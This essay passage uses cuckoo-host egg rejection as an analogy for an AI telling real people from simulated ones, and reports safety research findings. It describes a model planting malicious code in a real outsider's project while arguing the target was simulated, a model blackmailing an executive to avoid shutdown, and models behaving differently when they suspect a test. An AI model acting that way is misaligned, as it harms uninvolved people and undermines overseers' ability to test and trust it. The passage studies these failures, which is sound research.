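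The number of generations birds need to evolve rejection doesn't predict how long an AI would take, because developers can retrain an AI far faster than birds evolve. An AI is more likely to resemble the birds in how its rejection depends on pressure from substitutes. Suppose developers train an AI to screen out substitutes so well that they become rare. The remaining complaints will come mostly from real people it has turned away. Further training in response to those complaints would make it more lenient, just when nobody was testing whether it could still recognise a substitute. Humans would also face a deadline that birds do not, since they would have to correct the AI while they still could.

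A strict filter would deny care to some real people. With eight billion people in the world, wrongly rejecting 5% would exclude 400 million, and even an error rate of one in 10,000 would exclude 800,000. The errors would probably not be random. Warblers are most likely to throw out their own eggs when the colour is unusual, and an AI would be most likely to doubt people who differ from its idea of a typical human. Those might include people who speak through a machine, have few official records or let an AI write their messages.

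A lenient filter has a different problem, because software is easy to copy. Suppose the AI divides a fixed budget equally among everyone it accepts, with the same error rates as before. If there are ten simulated people for every human, humans receive just under half of the budget. If there are 1,000, humans receive less than 1%, and the AI would then have to reject about 99.9% of the simulations to leave them with half. Cuckoo hosts have never needed a filter that accurate, because a cuckoo lays one egg in a nest.

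Training on simulated users could also blur what an AI learns to count as human. A host that misimprints on a cuckoo chick may later reject its own young. If an AI's early "users" were mostly other AIs, and it was rewarded for treating them as people, it might wrongly come to see them as proper objects of care, and *b* would be zero from the start. If it learned instead that most apparent people it met were fake, it might dismiss a real one.

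The second mistake has already happened, although nobody has shown that simulated training caused it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and had deliberately given it internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person unconnected to the exercise, and reasoned that this person was a simulated character. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

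### What an AI could check

An AI has much better evidence than a bird. A warbler has to guess who laid an egg from the egg's appearance and perhaps from whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An AI could look up birth records, ask people who had known someone for years, or send a robot to check in person. It could also demand a cryptographic credential that is very hard to forge. The closest equivalent in birds is the call that superb fairy-wren chicks learn in the egg, and some cuckoos get past that.

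Fan-tailed gerygones make very few mistakes with cuckoo hatchlings, even in a dim nest. An AI that could trace a person's history might therefore have an error rate far below the 5% in the example. If it rejected only one human in 1,000 and still caught 90% of substitutes, screening at *b* = *c*/10 would be worthwhile once substitutes made up about 1% of candidates, rather than 36%.

However, anyone who controls all of an AI's inputs can fake both the person and the records of their origin. Researchers at the institute later put models through simulated hacking exercises in which another AI made up everything the models saw. In one run, Mythos 5 examined the GitHub website's security certificate, decided that nobody could have faked it and wrongly concluded that it was on the real site. In another, it correctly decided that the certificate and everything else were fabricated.

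Records also don't solve the problem of edited humans, because their origins are genuine. Better evidence changes only *h* and *a*. It lets an AI tell a person from a substitute but gives it no reason to care about the difference.

### How models treat real people and simulated ones

Experiments on current models mostly measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, and whether it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models worked as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the assistant learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

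A model that recognises a test of its conduct may also recognise what the testers hope to see, so this result may not reflect a lack of concern for real people. The figures also depend on what the model wrote about its beliefs, and the runs in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways.

Mythos 5 seemed to show the opposite pattern, describing its target as simulated while it did something harmful. The two results are compatible, because a model can think that the people around it are fake without thinking that anyone is grading its behaviour towards them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two beliefs in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the target was a real, uninvolved human. After about four additions,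 the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the target's project as a sign that the target was itself an AI, but a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that the target was simulated, and saw none that it was real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, although they had little direct evidence about how training produced it.

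This matters for the screening inequality, which treats *h* and *a* as fixed by the quality of the evidence. If a model's judgement favours whatever suits its task, its errors will be biased in that direction. In the incident, it was convenient to conclude that a real person did not count. An AI that could satisfy its care more easily with simulations would find it convenient to conclude that a simulated person did count. This extrapolates from hacking exercises to a very different kind of choice, but it suggests that good evidence of origin might not be enough.

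A more hopeful reading of the excuses is that Mythos 5 may give some weight to real people, or at least to rules about them. If it made no difference to Mythos 5 whether its target was real, it would have had no need to argue that the target was fake. But the models that carried out attacks explicitly considered the possibility of real harm in only 11–57% of those runs, depending on the model.

A model sometimes believes that people are simulated because someone told it so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models had less excuse than a bird deceived by a perfect egg, since they could examine their surroundings, but the people in charge had given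 them the false information.

Newer models seem to be more alert to tests. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* relays figures that Anthropic obtained by translating models' internal activity into text. The translations showed unspoken suspicion of a test in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use, so the models can to some extent tell tests from normal use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports the same trend at OpenAI.

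The effect on behaviour is less clear. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic published little about whether the choices became better or worse. In its written principles, it asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, because the consequences may be real. Applied to people, that rule would mean treating someone as real when in doubt, which makes sense for an AI that would do much more harm by mistreating a real person than by being considerate to a fake one.

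Test awareness also makes progress hard to measure. In a set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or just more suspicious. In the institute's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people catch an AI misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

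These findings show that models sometimes distinguish real situations from artificial ones, that they make serious mistakes in doing so, and that they can behave very differently when they judge a situation to be real. They do not show that any model values existing people, or that it would give up anything to help a real person instead of a simulated one. A more relevant experiment would let a model divide a fixed amount of help between a person whose existence it could verify and a simulated person who was easier to satisfy. The researchers could then see whether the model checked that the person existed, and how much satisfaction it would forgo to help them. They would probably have to use actual people, since a model that suspected a test could reasonably assume that both were simulated.
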